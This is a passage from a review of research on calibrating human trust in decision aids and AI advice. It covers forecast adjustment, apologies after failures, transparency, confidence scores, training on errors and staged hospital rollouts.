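An experiment that used only the good aid would find the same improvement from both measures. To tell the measures apart, researchers have to include a poor aid, or at least report separately how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies that reported the two separately. These studies often found that incorrect advice made people's diagnoses worse.

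### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to their 2015 work on the subject, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would use a model more if they could change its forecasts. In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They learned that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

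Some participants had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own. Others could choose the model and move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or choose it and overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts entirely. Study 2 had 1,040 online workers do the airline task from the 2015 paper. Study 3 returned to the student task with 816 online workers and tighter limits on changes. The table shows how many people chose the model.

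| Study | No changes | Small changes to every forecast | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 2 | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| 3 | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | not tested |

About as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by at most two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten. Those who chose it also adjusted the forecasts by less, on average, than the limit allowed. In Study 3, their average adjustments were 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under the three limits, from loosest to tightest.

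In Studies 1 and 3, people who could make small changes to the model's forecasts were more accurate than those who could make none. In Study 2, the improvement could have been due to chance (p = .097). People who could overrule ten forecasts did no better than those who could change nothing. The gains came from using the model more, since the adjustments added little. In the last round of Study 4, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who left it alone and 24.5 for those who used their own forecasts.

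Study 4 also examined what happens after people see errors. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. Participants who had to use the model's exact forecasts then became less satisfied and less confident, while those who could adjust them did not change significantly. For the next ten forecasts, 30 per cent of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to.

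These effects on disuse are large, but the studies cannot show whether letting people adjust forecasts restores the right amount of trust, because both models were fairly accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues say they cannot be sure that people would use a much worse one. Being allowed to move a forecast by two percentiles gives the user no information about the model's quality, so it might make a bad model just as attractive. The calmer reaction to errors also helps only when the model is worth keeping, since people would take longer to give up on a bad one.

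A tight limit also stops people from correcting large errors. Suppose a typing mistake leads the model to place a student at the 10th percentile instead of the 70th. With a limit of two percentiles, a user who notices the mistake can raise the forecast only to the 12th. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues, which found that experts at supply-chain companies made forecasts more accurate when their adjustments were large but not when they were small. A two-percentile limit would allow only the small ones. It therefore suits tasks like those in the experiments, where the user has almost no information beyond what the model uses.

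### Apologies and denials

In a 2004 experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, participants watched a job candidate respond to an accusation of filing a tax return incorrectly. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) tested whether the same holds for machines.

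The 65 students in the analysis played taxi drivers who chose between fares with the help of an aid, which failed in 40 of every 200 trials. In one block of trials, messages attributed the failures to incompetence, such as missing a traffic jam. In the other block, the messages blamed a lack of integrity, meaning that the aid gave the fare to another driver because this suited the company. After each failure, half of the students saw an apology and the other half saw a denial of fault. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each block.

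| | Competence failures | Integrity failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Denial | 66.8 | 71.2 |

After apologies, trust was significantly lower when the failures concerned integrity. After denials, the type of failure made no significant difference. But the experiment cannot show that either message repaired trust, because nobody saw failures without a message and nobody rated their trust before the failures began.

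The aid was right 80 per cent of the time in both blocks, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the results. Some loss of trust after an integrity failure is still reasonable, because an aid that serves the company at the driver's expense will probably do so again. Drivers who received an apology were told this, while those who received a denial were told that the company's rules were to blame, although they were just as likely to lose the next fare. If denials do keep trust higher after such failures, the extra trust is unwarranted. The evidence that they do is weak, since a gap of ten points between groups of about 30 people could be chance.

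In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured people's trust in a robot immediately before and after it apologised for a failure. Thirty university students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam blocks and, in a separate task, counted the bricks left in storage. Fetching is physical work, but the count is closer to a decision aid's output because the participant had to use it. In each task the robot first succeeded and then failed. Its screen then showed a sad face while a recorded voice apologised and asked for a second chance. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

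| | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching blocks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The robot's performance did not justify this recovery. According to the description of the procedure, participants rated their trust again before the robot attempted anything else, although a later passage mentions a retry. In the next task the robot succeeded once and then failed again, ending with as many failures as successes. Average trust was then 61.0, only about four points below its level before participants worked with the robot.

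The apology may not have caused the recovery. The study had no comparison group without an apology, so people might have rated the robot higher simply because the shock of the failure had passed.

After the apology in the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. The share of participants who would have given the robot another task was 90 per cent after one failure and 63 per cent after two. Some who started with a poor opinion of robots said that on a noisy building site, they would rather have immediate action than an apology. An apology followed by a successful second attempt would give people a reason to trust the robot again, but any recovery in trust might be due mostly to the success.

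### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Transparency, meaning how much of its reasoning an aid displays, could help people judge each recommendation on its merits. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. For each of 120 missions, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles, one of which the aid recommended. The aid was right in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions.

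All participants saw the aid's scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards the aid had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each. These participants could see, for instance, that the aid had left out a thunderstorm on one vehicle's route.

The extra detail cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. It had no significant effect on trust, which varied with the aid's reliability. People rated their trust in the 90 per cent reliable aid at 3.14 out of 5 on average, and in the 65 per cent aid at 2.30. By the test above, this is a good result, because the fuller display did not make the less reliable aid seem more trustworthy.

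The extra detail also raised the hit rate from 88 to 94 per cent and removed the gap in hit rates between the two aids. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented disuse of the less reliable aid. But a hit required both following a correct recommendation and correctly judging whether the information behind it was accurate, so someone who followed good advice but missed a harmless error in the calculation did not score one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people getting better at spotting errors rather than following the aid more often.

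Transparency did not help people reject wrong recommendations. People using the 90 per cent reliable aid rejected 67 per cent of them with the simpler display and 65 per cent with the fuller one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the details when the aid was usually right, but did not track where people looked. The estimates are imprecise because this aid gave faulty information in only about 12 missions per person, and not all of those faults led to a wrong recommendation.

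More recent work found that extra detail can even make people less likely to reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. With a richer display, people followed correct advice more often (77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent).

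People thus followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often, so they had become more compliant but hardly better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was right for 75 per cent of the cars, so the change would still yield about five more good decisions per 100, assuming that everyone who overrides wrong advice finds the right answer. With an AI that was right only 40 per cent of the time, the same change would yield about one fewer good decision per 100.

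The separate assessments changed people's decisions only when the assessments agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not, so agreement was not evidence that the AI was right. Participants had no way to know this, and agreement between two sources is often a good sign elsewhere. More surprisingly, they ignored disagreement, which the researchers had expected to make them more careful. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means, but they have not tested this.

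Written explanations have a mixed record too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an AI's predictions made people more accurate, and adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none and found no difference in people's confidence or in how much they said they relied on the AI.

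Explanations seem more useful when they give people something to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people made better decisions about when to rely on an AI if they were shown where and why it might fail than if they were given general explanations of its reasoning.

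### Showing how confident the aid is

A confidence score can vary from one recommendation to the next, so it could encourage people to follow good advice and discourage them from following bad advice. For this to work, the score must be higher when the aid is right, people must respond to it, and they must have a better option when the score is low.

Knowing that an AI is unsure helps people only if they have a better option than its advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a 2020 experiment by Y. Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. The paper also reports that hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. Hedging therefore replaces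 misuse with disuse, whereas most measures restore too much trust.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Showing the AI's confidence brought people's answers closer to its advice when the advice was right and reduced their reliance on it when it was wrong. Questions that prompted people to think critically about the advice also helped, though people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, by contrast, confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched to the AI's answer.

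AI systems are often overconfident, but people can learn to correct for this. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common. The colours were equally common, so participants could learn only from the AI's confidence score and from feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time.

When the AI's confidence scores were accurate enough to take at face value, people judged 72 per cent of its right answers to be right in the first ten trials and 90 per cent in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they judged to be right fell from 48 to 18 per cent. Few other measures improve both kinds of judgement. When the AI was overconfident, people accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers as right at first, but 19 per cent by the end.

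In the group for whom high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, some people did not learn to judge its answers well. Over the last 20 trials, 44 per cent of this group still judged no more than 60 per cent of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups.

This experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, so an ideal observer could have told whether an answer was right 97 per cent of the time. Participants also got immediate feedback, which doctors often lack. A 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, also described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, found that people's acceptance of advice depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the AI's stated confidence. A score may therefore lose influence if it often turns out to be wrong.

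### Preparing people for errors

Training can give people feedback that they won't get at work. In the spacecraft experiment, students who had seen an early failure checked the aid more carefully afterwards, which is the best evidence that training should include errors. Li and Steyvers's results also support this, although neither experiment followed people from a training course into a real job.

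Trainers can't rely on random cases to show trainees an aid's errors. If the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, about one trainee in eight would see no errors in 20 random cases, and if it is right 99 per cent of the time, about four in five would see none. Including extra errors solves this, but trainers would also need to state the real error rate so that trainees don't think the aid is worse than it is. Many organisations may prefer to demonstrate a new aid on cases it gets right. Quinn's practice trials did this to build trust, using an aid that never failed.

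Telling people about an aid's limits is easier than training them, but the effect depends on what they are told. Telling them its average error is not enough. Everyone in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* knew the model's average error, yet more than half of those who could not adjust its forecasts refused to use them. Saying nothing is also risky. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* did not tell participants whether an AI had been validated, and it suggests they probably assumed that it had been and that it was free of errors.

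The 2023 finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues supports Madhavan and colleagues' suggestion that users should learn an aid's specific weaknesses. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* proposes a future experiment that would give some participants explicit information about a tool's pattern of errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have also studied introductory materials and information about accuracy, and that appropriate reliance is still hard to achieve.

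### Silent trials and staged introduction

Staff don't see an aid's output during a silent trial, so they cannot lose trust in it because of errors its developers are still correcting. The aid also cannot influence the outcomes used to judge it.

A useful silent trial may need many cases. Suppose an aid detects 82 per cent of sepsis cases, and a hospital wants to estimate that figure to within about five percentage points. By a standard calculation for 95 per cent confidence, it needs about 230 patients with sepsis. If one patient in 50 develops sepsis, the trial has to cover about 11,500 patients. The hospital would also learn how many alerts each ward would have received per shift, and could choose the alarm threshold before any nurse had to answer an alert.

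In a staged introduction, the organisation then brings the aid to one ward or office at a time. It should decide in advance what result would make it stop. If 38 per cent of alerts were true in the silent trial but only 20 of the first 100 are true on the first ward, bad luck alone would produce a result that poor less than one time in 1,000. The hospital should pause the rollout and find out what has changed. Without a rule, managers may explain away a poor start because they have already promised a launch date.

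Reasoning and experience of past failures support both measures, but no experiment appears to have shown that they protect or restore trust. Health workers often ask for local testing, but the Duke physicians' doubts about Sepsis Watch suggest that good test results alone may not earn staff's trust.

A staged introduction could provide the missing evidence. A hospital could choose at random which wards receive the aid first, and tell staff on only some of those wards what the silent trial had found. It could ask staff on every ward to estimate how often the aid is right, both before the launch and at intervals afterwards. Comparing those estimates with the aid's measured reliability would show whether the information had brought trust closer to the right level or had only raised it.
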